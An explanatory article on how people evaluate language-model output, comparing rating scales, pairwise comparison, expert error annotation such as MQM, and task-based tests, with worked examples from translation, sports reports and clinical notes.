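# Expert error annotation as an alternative to rating scales for evaluating language model text

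## Four ways of judging machine-written text

Human evaluation of machine-written text means asking people to judge text that a computer program has written, or measuring what happens when they use that text. The programs translate documents, turn tables of figures into prose, summarise conversations and answer questions. Most of them today are large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. Automatic metrics can score this output far faster than people can, for instance by counting the words it shares with a human-written version, but a metric is trustworthy only if its scores follow those of careful human judges. A weak human evaluation therefore also undermines any metric checked against it.

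People can judge a text in four main ways. They can rate it on a scale, choose between it and another text, mark individual errors in it, or use it to carry out a task while somebody records how well they do. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen who has worked on natural language generation since about 1990, divides the methods differently. In his lecture *Human Evaluation*, he groups rating with choosing and separates laboratory tasks from trials of a system in real use.

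### What each method yields and costs

A rating scale is a fixed set of scores that a person uses to judge a whole text or one quality of it, such as accuracy or readability. The common five- or seven-point kind is called a Likert scale, and other scales run from 0 to 100. Some of the points often have written descriptions. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used a scale from 0 to 6 for translations. A 6 meant that the meaning matched the source completely and the grammar was correct, a 4 that most of the meaning was kept, with perhaps a few grammar mistakes, and a 0 that nearly all the information was lost. Each text gets one number, and averaging these numbers gives a score for each system. Rating is quick and needs little training, but a 4 may reflect one serious fault or several trivial ones, and the score doesn't show which.

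Ratings remain common. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 284 computational linguistics papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer generated texts. Likert scales appeared in 22% of the papers, other numeric scales in 21%, yes-or-no judgments in 26% and pairwise comparisons in 22%, with some papers using more than one form. The studies were mostly small, with a median of three annotators and 170 samples among papers that reported these figures. The survey excluded translation and did not count error marking as a separate form, so it does not show how common error marking has become.

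In comparative judgment, evaluators choose between texts instead of scoring each one separately. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. Professional translators saw two translations of the same passage and said whether one was better, much better or about the same. The worse translation received a penalty of one point, or two if it was much worse, and the systems were ranked by their average penalty. The method comes from psychology and assumes that people compare two things more reliably than they score one alone. It produces an order of preference, but doesn't establish whether the preferred text is fit for use or record why the evaluator chose it.

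Error annotation means marking each problem in a text, usually with its category and severity. The annotator works through the output one segment at a time, usually a sentence or paragraph, and highlights each stretch of text that is wrong, called an error span. The category is the kind of problem, and the severity is how much it matters, for example minor, major or critical. An expert annotator has the training or experience to recognise errors in the subject, such as a doctor reading clinical notes. Developers can use the resulting list of errors to make repairs, and evaluators can count the errors, sort them or turn them into a score.

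The best-known error-marking protocol for translation is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which experts mark each error span with a category and severity, and a formula computes the score. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate that annotating a segment with MQM costs up to about ten times as much as rating it. Trained experts can cost twice as much as the translators or bilingual speakers who give scores, and finding and classifying each error takes extra work. The estimate is rough and relies partly on anecdotal evidence about how fast people rate. Song and colleagues had the same professional translators do both MQM and a task of choosing between two translations, and estimated that choosing cost only about a third less. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because choosing requires reading two texts at once, but they suggest that much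 of the cost of error marking comes from hiring experts.

Outside translation, the figures are more concrete. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, paid about US$30 to have three people mark the factual errors in a 300-word basketball report, and spent another 30 minutes of their own time on each report. Annotation by doctors costs more. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues had five general practitioners listen to 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each. For every consultation, the doctors corrected five notes, one written by the consulting doctor and four by software, and then listed the incorrect statements and omissions. Each doctor worked about 30 hours, or roughly half an hour per consultation,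 and was paid the standard rate for a British GP.

A task test measures whether the text helps someone do something. In the same study, Moramarco and colleagues found that the doctors took an average of 136 seconds to correct a generated note and 97 seconds to correct a colleague's. Reiter's lecture describes a harder test, in which doctors and nurses recommended treatment from old patient data. Some saw a generated text, some a graph and some a doctor's summary. The doctors' summaries led to the best decisions, and the generated texts did about as well as the graphs. Such results come closest to what a buyer or a patient cares about. They also depend on the screen layout, the users' training and workplace routine, so the text may not be the cause of a poor result.

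Testing outside the laboratory is even more expensive. In a trial of computer-written advice on quitting smoking, also described in Reiter's lecture, the researchers waited six months and then used saliva samples to check who had stopped. A fixed letter did at least as well as the generated ones. Reiter (2021) complained that many researchers saw little difference between a clinical trial with 2,500 subjects and asking 50 online workers to score texts out of five. If a flawed text could hurt someone, an ethics board must also approve the experiment before real users see the text.

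### Two notes from one consultation

An invented case shows how the methods differ. A patient tells a doctor about three weeks of chest tightness when walking the dog, and mentions an allergy to penicillin. Two systems each write a note of the consultation.

> **Note A (invented).** Patient reports a three-week history of chest tightness, which comes on when walking the dog.

> **Note B (invented).** Patient reports chest tightness for about a month, which comes on when walking to work. Sleeps well. Allergic to penicillin.

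Both read smoothly, and each could earn 4 out of 5. On ratings alone the systems tie. An expert annotator with access to the consultation would produce something like this:

| Note | Error span | Category | Severity | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No span: text missing | Omission | Major | Penicillin allergy left out; a later prescriber could rely on this note |
| B | "about a month" | Incorrect statement | Minor | Patient said three weeks |
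| B | "walking to work" | Incorrect statement | Minor | Patient said walking the dog; exertion is still the trigger |
| B | "Sleeps well" | Hallucination | Minor | Nobody discussed sleep |

An omission is information that the reader needs and the source contains but the output leaves out. A hallucination is a statement that the source does not support or, if there is no source, a statement that is false or invented. Read strictly, this definition also covers the wrong duration and the walk to work, and some schemes would group all three of Note B's errors together. The missing allergy has no words to highlight, so the annotator needs another way to record it. Kocmi and colleagues provide a special tag for this.

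Note A has fewer errors and Note B has milder ones. Which note scores better depends on how many minor errors outweigh a major one, and the evaluator has to state that number. In a side-by-side comparison, annotators weigh the errors without recording how. A doctor would probably pick Note B because of the allergy, while a reader without medical training might pick Note A for keeping to what the patient said, and the data would record each choice as one vote, without the reason.

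A task test could favor either note, depending on the task. If the doctor who saw the patient has to correct the note, Note A may well do better, provided the doctor remembers the allergy, because it needs one short addition and Note B needs three changes. If someone has to choose an antibiotic six months later from the note alone, only Note A is dangerous. The evaluator has to know which use matters before running the test.

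### How error marking reached language models

Translation companies were counting errors long before researchers took up the practice. Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit (2013), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, trace it to two industry checklists: the LISA QA Model, from the 1990s, which listed 25 types of error for software and documents, and SAE J2450, from 2001, which listed seven for car service manuals. Reviewers graded each error by severity and calculated a percentage score, and a client could require at least 99%. But companies adapted the lists, so a translation that scored 99% under one version might score 93% under another.

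In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014) responded to that muddle with a common catalogue of issue types, which had 114 entries by October 2014. Each project could take the few it needed. They called error marking analytic and rating holistic, and considered both useful. They thought a holistic judgment suited someone who must decide quickly whether a text meets its specification and does not need to repair it.

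WMT, the annual conference and competition for machine translation, began in 2006 with ratings of meaning and fluency, switched to ranking in 2008 and adopted scores from 0 to 100 in 2017. Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to WMT translations in 2021. They reasoned that people who score or rank a translation are already reacting to its errors, so it is better to have them record the errors and to calculate scores from those. Professional translators marked the errors in ten sets of translations, including human ones, for each of two language pairs. The resulting rankings differed substantially from those based on WMT's own ratings.

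Researchers were also applying the same idea to other kinds of text. Thomson and Reiter studied basketball reports that neural networks had written from tables of match statistics. Their annotators, who followed the sport and had passed a qualifying test, found 418 errors in 21 reports, about 20 per report. An example that Thomson and Reiter pieced together from system output shows why it helps to know the subject. In one sentence, Marc Gasol leads the Grizzlies with 18 points, although a teammate had 24. In the next, Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. He did score 15, but for the other team, so "added" is misleading, and only someone who knows or checks the teams will notice.

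In *Lets use error annotations to evaluate systems!* (2022), Reiter drew on these studies and the work on consultation notes to make a general case for error marking. Reiter considered it more expensive and more meaningful than ratings, but less so on both counts than task tests. Reiter argued that nothing replaces measuring usefulness directly, but that error marking is the best alternative where that is impossible, especially when the content has to be correct. It may even be better than a task test for showing developers what to fix.

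This is a position paper, and Reiter contributed to two of its three examples. Its claim that marked errors predict usefulness rests largely on Moramarco and colleagues, who found that the time doctors took to correct a note had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of errors in it, compared with 0.38 for the note's length. The link is real, but the study's design accounts for part of it, because correcting a note means fixing its errors and the doctors compiled their error lists from their own corrections. A test with a different task, such as the antibiotic decision above, would be stronger evidence.

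LLMs have since made the case for error annotation more pressing. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, observes that their output is almost always fluent and readable, so asking about readability reveals little. Evaluators now pay more attention to accuracy, omissions and whether the text fits its context. Comparison with a human-written reference is also less useful when the machine's version may be the better one. Reiter suggests that rating scales work less well for these subtler problems, especially when the raters are online workers, who may pass the job to a chatbot. More evaluations now ask knowledgeable people to mark specific errors, which can be rare. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in LLM-written medical notes and reported a hallucination rate of 1.47% and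 an omission rate of 3.45%.

Reiter expects far more testing of real-world effects by 2036, and does not see error marking as the final form of evaluation. One of the paper's examples, a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues, shows what error marking can miss. LLMs answered health questions well when researchers gave them a written scenario, but much worse when the questions came from members of the public, who often explained themselves unclearly. An expert who marked only the answers to the written scenarios would have found few errors.

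## Why rating scales work poorly for fluent text

Rating scales worked reasonably well when machine output was bad, because raters could easily spot garbled translations and score them lower. Freitag and colleagues warned that ratings become less informative as texts improve, because rater noise and bias can hide the small differences that remain. Readers also have little reason to check a sentence for errors when it reads smoothly.

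### One set of translations, four sets of judgments

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to annotate English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from the news task of WMT's 2020 competition. WMT had already scored nearly all of them, using researchers and translators for English to German and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, for Chinese to English. For comparison, the team also had crowdworkers and six professional translators per language pair rate the segments on the 0-to-6 scale. Six other professionals per pair did the MQM annotation.

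These are some of the English-to-German results. A higher rating is better, and a lower MQM score is better.

| Translation | WMT rank | Crowd rating | Professional rating | MQM score | MQM rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 | 3 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 | 4 |
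| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 5.03 | 3.79 | 2.25 | 5 |
| Online-A (machine) | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 | 10 |

The human paraphrase moved furthest, from last place under WMT's ratings to third under MQM, ahead of every machine translation. Linguists had made it by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. In Chinese to English, a human translation rose from last of nine to second of ten. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original.

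The systems evaluated in 2021 are now outdated, and *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translations have overtaken the human reference on accuracy. The 2021 evidence about evaluation methods is still useful, but it needs careful reading because WMT's ratings and the MQM annotation differed in more than the method. MQM used professionals throughout and three annotators per segment, while WMT had on average less than one usable rating per segment. WMT's Chinese-to-English raters also compared each translation with a human translation instead of with the Chinese source.

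Professionals who only gave ratings mostly reproduced the MQM ranking and also placed every human translation above every machine system. So much of the correction seems to have come from hiring professionals, and less from having them mark errors. The two methods agreed much less on individual segments, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Averages over thousands of segments can rank systems sensibly even when the score for any one segment doesn't reliably reflect its faults.

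### Scores bunch near the top

Crowdworkers' average scores for all ten English-to-German versions fell between 4.85 and 5.31, a range of 0.46 points. When professionals rated the same translations on the same scale, their average scores had a range of 1.84 points, four times as wide. The scale could show these differences, but the crowdworkers either didn't see them or didn't think they deserved a lower score.

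Expert scores can bunch together too. In Kocmi and colleagues' Error Span Annotation (ESA) protocol, annotators mark errors as minor or major, then choose a score from 0 to 100. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* found that seven of eight systems were statistically indistinguishable in a sample of WMT's ESA scores. Because the annotators marked errors before scoring, this doesn't test ratings alone, but it shows that scores can bunch even when raters have looked for faults. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) found the same problem with a simpler scale on a counselling task. Assessors rated 73% of the outputs from both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as "Good", and had to rank outputs against each other to separate models that tied.

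Adding more points to the scale may not help. *What Is Missing* (2026) cites psychological research in which the measurement benefits levelled off at about seven categories, and people repeated their own ratings less consistently on scales with more than ten. Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't solve the problem either. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), LLM judges used a 1 to 10 scale to score summaries by five models on three public datasets, and every average for hallucination was at least 9.972.

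Ratings may bunch together because the texts are equally good. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes the 2024 WMT test set as nearly solved for widely used languages, with errors becoming rare. Error annotation can't separate systems that make hardly any errors, so evaluators then need harder source texts. But texts can also all get top scores because raters missed their errors, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right. An expert's error annotations can help distinguish the two cases.

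### One number merges different faults

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how much weight raters give to different errors when choosing an overall score. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each text contained each of ten types of error. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each type lowered the overall score.

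Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material had much smaller effects, although these are usually the faults evaluators most want to catch. The estimate for factual errors may be too low because it relies on crowdworkers, who miss many of them, and the regression can't connect an unnoticed error with the score. Four types of error showed no effect, but they were also the rarest, each appearing in less than 1% of texts.

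Evaluators often respond to this problem by asking for several scores, one for each quality. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that people may not judge these qualities separately. Three researchers at the University of Aveiro judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They scored criteria such as correctness, depth, relevance and bias from 1 to 5 in the first two rounds, and reported errors in the third. Two analysts compared the scores with the written explanations. The evaluators often justified a correctness score by citing depth or how current the information was, and a relevance score by citing bias or consistency. The analysts concluded that, in practice, the evaluators had reduced the long list of criteria to a few impressions of whether the answer was complete, clear and natural.

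The study is small and qualitative, with everyone from one institution, so it can't show how common this is. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed crowdworkers some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. These responses deserved low marks for relevance, but the mismatch didn't make their facts any less true, and the instructions told people to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in the mismatched responses. Their poor overall impression had apparently affected how they judged the facts, which psychologists call a halo effect.

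Agreement can also be misleading when evaluators give the same verdict because of different faults. In the last round of the Aveiro study, all three evaluators gave the same verdict on an answer about AI in public schools. One thought the answer was out of date, another that it was incomplete, and the third that it was off topic.

### Raters use the scale differently

Two people can notice the same fault and score it differently. When Oliveira and colleagues asked three evaluators to rate the relevance of an answer on travel schedules, one gave the minimum score because it lacked a train timetable. Another also noted the missing timetable but gave the middle score. The third gave the maximum without comment. The average is 3, which suggests mild approval even though two of the three evaluators couldn't find the information they wanted.

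Training and written guidance reduce this problem but do not remove it. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) describes 15 Korean speakers who scored model responses from 1 to 5. They had a half-hour training session, a scoring rubric and an example of an answer worth 5. Two people scored each response. They gave the same score in 52.2% of cases, differed by one point in 30.7% and differed by more than one point in 17.1%.

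Another option is to correct the scores statistically. WMT standardises each score against the same rater's other scores, so that a strict rater doesn't pull down whichever systems they happen to see. For Chinese to English in 2020, this correction moved DeepMind's system from first to sixth and VolcTrans from fifth to first. The raw averages of the eight machine systems lay within 1.5 points of each other on a 100-point scale, so small differences in rater habits could reorder them. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) trains a small neural network to learn how each judge uses a scale from 1 to 4. Such a model needs enough scores from each judge to learn their habits, which a one-off evaluation with three raters may not provide.

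Error annotators differ in strictness too. Among the professionals who annotated Chinese-to-English translations for Freitag and colleagues, the strictest averaged 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient 3.50. But their marks help explain such gaps. In the English-to-German group, one annotator barely used the category for awkward style, while another used it more than most. A project manager can settle that with a clearer instruction, whereas ratings of 3 and 5 don't show what the raters disagreed about.

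### Fluency, length and confidence raise scores for accuracy

Judging how a sentence sounds takes far less effort than checking a fact. Hosking and colleagues tested whether people judge accuracy by how a text sounds instead of checking it. They gave several LLMs the same tasks with different hidden instructions about style, such as to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in 1,500 responses and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully annotated a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

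| Style instruction | Responses in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Responses in which the authors found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns show opposite trends. Crowdworkers trusted the authoritative responses most, although the authors found the most errors in them. The cautious responses had fewer errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers reported more errors in them than in any others. These figures exclude responses in which the model refused to answer.

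The authors' sample had only about 60 responses in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to a few texts and may be due to chance. They also don't claim to be unbiased judges. But the gap between them and the crowdworkers is much too large to be explained by chance or bias. It is evidence against error marking by non-experts as well as against ratings, because these crowdworkers were looking for errors, one type at a time, and still missed most of the errors the authors found.

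Overall quality scores also rose with perceived confidence, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't establish that confidence raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more confident. People also preferred longer responses, until the text became repetitive. The Aveiro evaluators similarly took length and the number of references as signs of quality, often without establishing whether the references were relevant. One question was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. The response from Google's Gemini correctly stated that the charter doesn't exist but then listed changes to it, and none of the three evaluators reported the contradiction.

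### A careless rater leaves no trace

Researchers can't tell from a score of 4 whether the rater checked the text for ten minutes or glanced at it. They can look for careless raters by planting texts with an obvious fault, but few report doing so. Mei and colleagues found that only 6% of the papers in their survey filtered out poor-quality responses with methods such as attention checks, and only 22% described any procedure for ensuring annotation quality.

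Raters can agree often without reading carefully, particularly when most texts get the same score. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained in-house raters scored each LLM response, and all three chose the same score 81% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Play Favorites* attributes the gap to the very uneven spread of scores. If nine texts in ten deserve a 5, a rater who gives every text a 5 without reading it will match a careful colleague nine times in ten. The raters in this study had also passed planted checks, so the low alpha isn't evidence that they were careless.

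Marked errors are easier to audit than ratings. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, hired 124 crowdworkers to compare short LLM-written hotel highlights with the hotels' descriptions and mark unsupported statements. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, which included a planted highlight about views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai, despite pilot studies, screening and a bonus for passing. Experts at the travel company trivago then inspected 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32 of them. Some workers had apparently marked information as wrong because they couldn't find it quickly in a long description.

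Crowdsourced error marking did poorly here, and it cost almost £800. But the team could see what had gone wrong, because each mark was a claim about particular words that somebody else could check. A faithfulness score of 3 out of 5 would have given the experts much less to examine. Auditing the marks doesn't show whether an unmarked passage is correct or was never read, so someone has to search the text again to find out.

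Raters who pass an attention check may still be poor judges of facts. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers scored the misplaced responses lower than the other text in the pair over 97% of the time, so most were clearly paying attention. In the second experiment, which used a similar set-up, crowdworkers overlooked most of the factual errors.

### A score does not locate the fault

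Professionals gave the eTranslation system 3.68 out of 6 for English to German, but a developer cannot tell from that score whether to work on grammar, vocabulary or meaning. The more useful MQM annotation showed that eTranslation had the lowest fluency penalty of any machine, but that several competitors did better on accuracy. For the machines as a group, mistranslated words and phrases added about four times as many penalty points as in the ordinary human translations. A developer could examine the passages containing those errors directly.

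Written comments can provide part of this information with less effort. *What Is Missing* derives each score from a short critique of what a response lacks, so someone can later check whether the criticism was relevant and whether the standard stayed the same across texts. A comment such as "leaves out the medication" explains a low score, but it doesn't guarantee that the critic looked for other omissions, and it is harder to count than a mark with a category.

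### Ratings and errors in 100 discharge summaries

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study at the University of California, San Francisco, used both rating scales and expert error annotation on the same medical texts. It covered 100 hospital stays of three to six days and had 22 reviewers, all physicians. Without knowing which was which, reviewers compared the narrative a physician had written at discharge for each stay with one an LLM had written from the clinical notes. They rated the summaries and chose between them, and the hospital specialists among them also searched for inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations. Two specialists checked each case separately, and another person merged the errors that both had found.

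| Measure | LLM | Physician | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 | No |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 | Yes |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 | Yes |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 | Yes |
| Unique errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 | Yes |
| Potential harm per error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 | No |
| Potential harm of whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 | Yes |

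The LLM's summaries contained 60% more errors than the physicians' summaries, but reviewers' ratings of overall quality did not reflect the difference, and reviewers had no clear preference between the two. Omissions made up most of the gap, averaging 1.75 per LLM summary and 0.86 per physician summary. Inaccuracies were also more common in the LLM's summaries, at 0.93 per summary compared with 0.65, while hallucinations were about equally common in both.

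The more specific ratings did better. The lower score for comprehensiveness correctly reflected the LLM's omissions, though it didn't show which facts were missing. None of the specific scales covered accuracy, so the study can't show whether such a scale would have detected the extra inaccuracies. The rating of potential harm for the whole summary differed between the two sets, perhaps because several small errors add up. But the specialists who gave this rating had been searching for errors, and it might not work as well without that search.

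The overall scores may have been right. Reviewers may have noticed that the LLM omitted more and decided that its shorter, clearer text made up for it. The typical error was also about as harmful in one set as in the other, and both sets scored below 1 out of 7 for overall harm. But reviewers found six errors in the LLM's summaries and five in the physicians' that could have caused permanent harm, nearly all of them omissions. A hospital that had only the ratings would know that the two sets were about equally good, but not which summaries to correct before sending them out.

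### When a rating scale is enough

Ratings take little effort to collect, and they measure some things that error marks don't. The UCSF physicians found the LLM's summaries more concise and coherent, which no list of errors would have shown. Hosking and colleagues left ease of understanding off their list of errors because it was too subjective to mark as present or absent. Asking for a reader's overall impression is reasonable when that is what the evaluator wants to know. *From "Help" to Helpful* concluded that simple categories were generally sufficient for its counselling task and lightened the assessors' work, despite the ties at the top. Clear descriptions of what each score means also make ratings more consistent.

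Professionals' ratings can be good enough for comparing systems. Freitag and colleagues thought theirs were good enough for a competition like WMT, but recommended MQM when systems are close in quality. They pointed to two Chinese-to-English systems that were only 0.04 points apart on the rating scale and much further apart under MQM. MQM scores cover a wider range, which weakens this example. As a share of the distance between the best and worst versions, the gap was about 9% on the rating scale and about 12% under MQM.

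*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) offers more recent support. Professional translators judged over a million words of literary translation from 16 combinations of model and revision method, using both MQM and a score from 0 to 100. Both measures favoured the same revision method for all four models. The study's design may partly explain this agreement, since Hosking and colleagues found that people who have just checked for errors give overall scores that follow those errors more closely. The MQM categories also showed that revision improved fluency and style more reliably than accuracy, which the single score couldn't show.

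These results suggest that ratings are suitable for judging how well a text reads or which system people prefer, provided that the raters are qualified to judge the text and nobody needs to find particular faults. Expert error annotation seems better when one wrong or missing fact could matter, or when someone has to correct the text. If both accuracy and style matter, it seems best for experts to mark the errors and other people to give the ratings, so that the search for errors doesn't influence the scores.

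A small pilot can help when the choice between ratings and error annotation is unclear. After a batch of texts has been rated, an expert marks the errors in 30 of the highest-scoring texts without seeing the scores. If the expert finds serious errors, the ratings can't be trusted to catch them. If the expert finds none, ratings may be enough for low-risk text, but serious errors could still occur in almost one text out of ten. That is far too many for discharge summaries, so the expert should keep marking those.

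## Deciding what counts as an error

Two equally knowledgeable experts can mark different errors in the same text. One may mark anything the source doesn't support, and the other only false statements. Evaluators settle such differences beforehand with an error scheme, a document that defines the kinds of error and levels of severity and gives rules for awkward cases.

### What the text is for and what it must match

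Evaluators first have to decide what annotators will check the text against. Thomson and Reiter faced this choice with a basketball report that named the Suns' next opponent, although the system that wrote it had no information about future games. Annotators checking the report against the input data would mark the opponent's name as an invention. Thomson and Reiter chose to check against the real world instead, so the name was an error only if the Suns actually played somebody else.

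*Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) defends checking statements against real-world facts rather than only the system's input data. Useful summaries contain inferences, such as placing a Memphis home game in Memphis, and a strict comparison with the data would penalise these even when they are right. Annotators who follow basketball can also check facts on websites they already use, without learning what data each system received. If a system draws on the whole internet, it may be impossible to list the data it had.

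The argument is weaker for texts that serve as a record. "Sleeps well" in the invented Note B may be true of that patient, but a doctor who reads it later will assume that somebody asked. Annotators should therefore check consultation notes against the consultation. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) is equally strict about texts written from structured data. One of its example texts calls a television actor Indian, but the data give only the actor's occupation and date of birth. Under its guidelines, "Indian" is an error even if it is true.

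The purpose of the text also determines which faults belong in the scheme. Thomson and Reiter wanted to measure accuracy, so they left out clumsy style, though a translation agency could hardly ignore it. Purpose affects how many errors are tolerable too. Thomson and Reiter thought a published sports story should contain less than one factual error, and that reports supporting medical decisions should probably contain fewer than one error per thousand reports.

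### From experts' comments to categories

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) builds its scheme from experts' comments. The team consisted of three NASA scientists, a language-technology developer and a human-computer interaction researcher. Two of the scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and a system based on Mixtral, an open model from 2023, answered them using passages from those papers. The scientists then commented freely on each answer.

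Next, the two scientists and the developer gave the comments short labels, such as "hallucinated page numbers". They produced 49 labels. The developer and the scientists shared 20 of these, while 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists. For example, the developer noted that an answer about testing a microphone array lacked detail, and a scientist also saw that the tests were in the wrong order. The whole team grouped the labels into seven categories over three two-hour meetings.

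They dropped "misleading" as a label because it describes a consequence that many kinds of error can have, not a separate kind of error. Labels based on causes can also be hard to apply. One of their seven categories, system failures, includes cases where the software didn't retrieve the right passage. Recognising these requires technical knowledge, so the team left them out of the checklist they later gave to other scientists. A scheme is easier for annotators to apply if it covers only faults they can see by comparing the text with the source.

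Martin-Boyle and colleagues then tested the scheme with ten more scientists, who each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. In a two-hour session, each scientist commented freely on the answers, then went through a checklist of 31 questions, such as whether every page and table mentioned in the answer existed. The free comments again covered all seven categories and added a few types of error, such as invented equations. This suggests that the categories weren't specific to the original team, although the new scientists were also recruited through NASA's internal networks and worked in science and engineering.

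The checklist appeared to help the scientists notice errors they had overlooked. In the free comments, only one scientist reported false citation details, after noticing a mistake in their own name. In the checklist stage, eight did, according to the published table, although the text names only five. The numbers for most other errors were small. The checklist always came second, so the extra time and second look at each answer may also have helped. But a second look doesn't easily explain why the biggest gain was in citations, which most hadn't thought to check. The scientists found the checklist tiring, so a shorter one covering only the faults that experts tend to miss may work better.

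### Writing definitions and testing them

Short definitions leave a lot to the annotator. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) reuses the guidelines that Freitag and colleagues wrote for MQM, in which an addition is information in the translation that is not in the source. A translator who turns "the Fed" into "the US Federal Reserve" has added information, but many readers would welcome it. Examples on both sides of the line make a definition easier to apply. An entry for consultation notes might read:

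> **Incorrect statement (invented entry).** The note contradicts what the patient or doctor said. If the patient said three weeks, annotators mark "for about a month" but not "for several weeks", which is vaguer but still true. If nobody mentioned the subject, they use "Hallucination" instead.

Song and colleagues set similar limits. Their annotators accept rounded figures and variant spellings of a name, and count repeated material as a single error. These rules don't automatically suit other kinds of text, since rounding a drug dose may be harmful even though rounding a temperature in a weather summary is not.

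A pilot study shows which error definitions don't work. Thomson and Reiter replaced linguistic categories such as "incorrect referring expression", which some annotators struggled to understand, with plainer ones such as "incorrect name". Their pilot annotators also put many errors under "other". Thomson and Reiter then told annotators to use that category only as a last resort, and it accounted for 3 of the 418 errors in the main study.

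Annotators in the pilot also disagreed about the word "frontcourt", which some took to mean three players and others two. A glossary didn't reliably help, because people who thought they knew the word had no reason to look it up. It would probably be better to define the word in the instructions, or to accept any statement that is true under a common meaning.

At least two experts should mark the same pilot texts separately and then discuss where they differ. If one of them missed an error, a new rule won't help. If both noticed the same problem but only one counted it as an error, the scheme needs another rule. The evaluators should finalize the scheme before the main study starts, because error counts made under different definitions aren't comparable.

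### Few categories or many

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* introduced a translation protocol called RATE, partly in response to the length of MQM's list. The table compares RATE and MQM with the schemes for basketball reports and scientific question answering.

| Scheme | Text | Categories | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson and Reiter | Basketball reports | Six: name, number, word, context, not checkable, other | None |
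| MQM core list | Translations | 8 categories with 36 subcategories; the main categories include accuracy, fluency, terminology and style | Usually minor, major and critical |
| RATE | Translations | Ten in two groups. Meaning: mistranslation, undertranslation, overtranslation, omission. Form: grammar, fluency, style, inconsistency, named entities, do-not-translate | Five |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Answers about scientific papers | Seven categories with 20 error patterns: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, question interpretation, synthesis, formatting, system failures | None |

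Separate categories are useful when the errors in them need different fixes. Martin-Boyle and colleagues kept incorrect answers separate from incomplete ones for this reason, since a false figure has to be corrected and a missing one added. In the basketball study, one system averaged 6.0 number errors per report, compared with 9.3 and 10.9 for the other two, but it made the most context errors. The systems had described different games, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it shows what a developer could learn from the categories.

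Sorting errors into categories can also show which kinds an automatic metric misses. Thomson and Reiter checked a metric that extracts facts from a report and compares them with the game data. It caught 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and it could not detect the other kinds.

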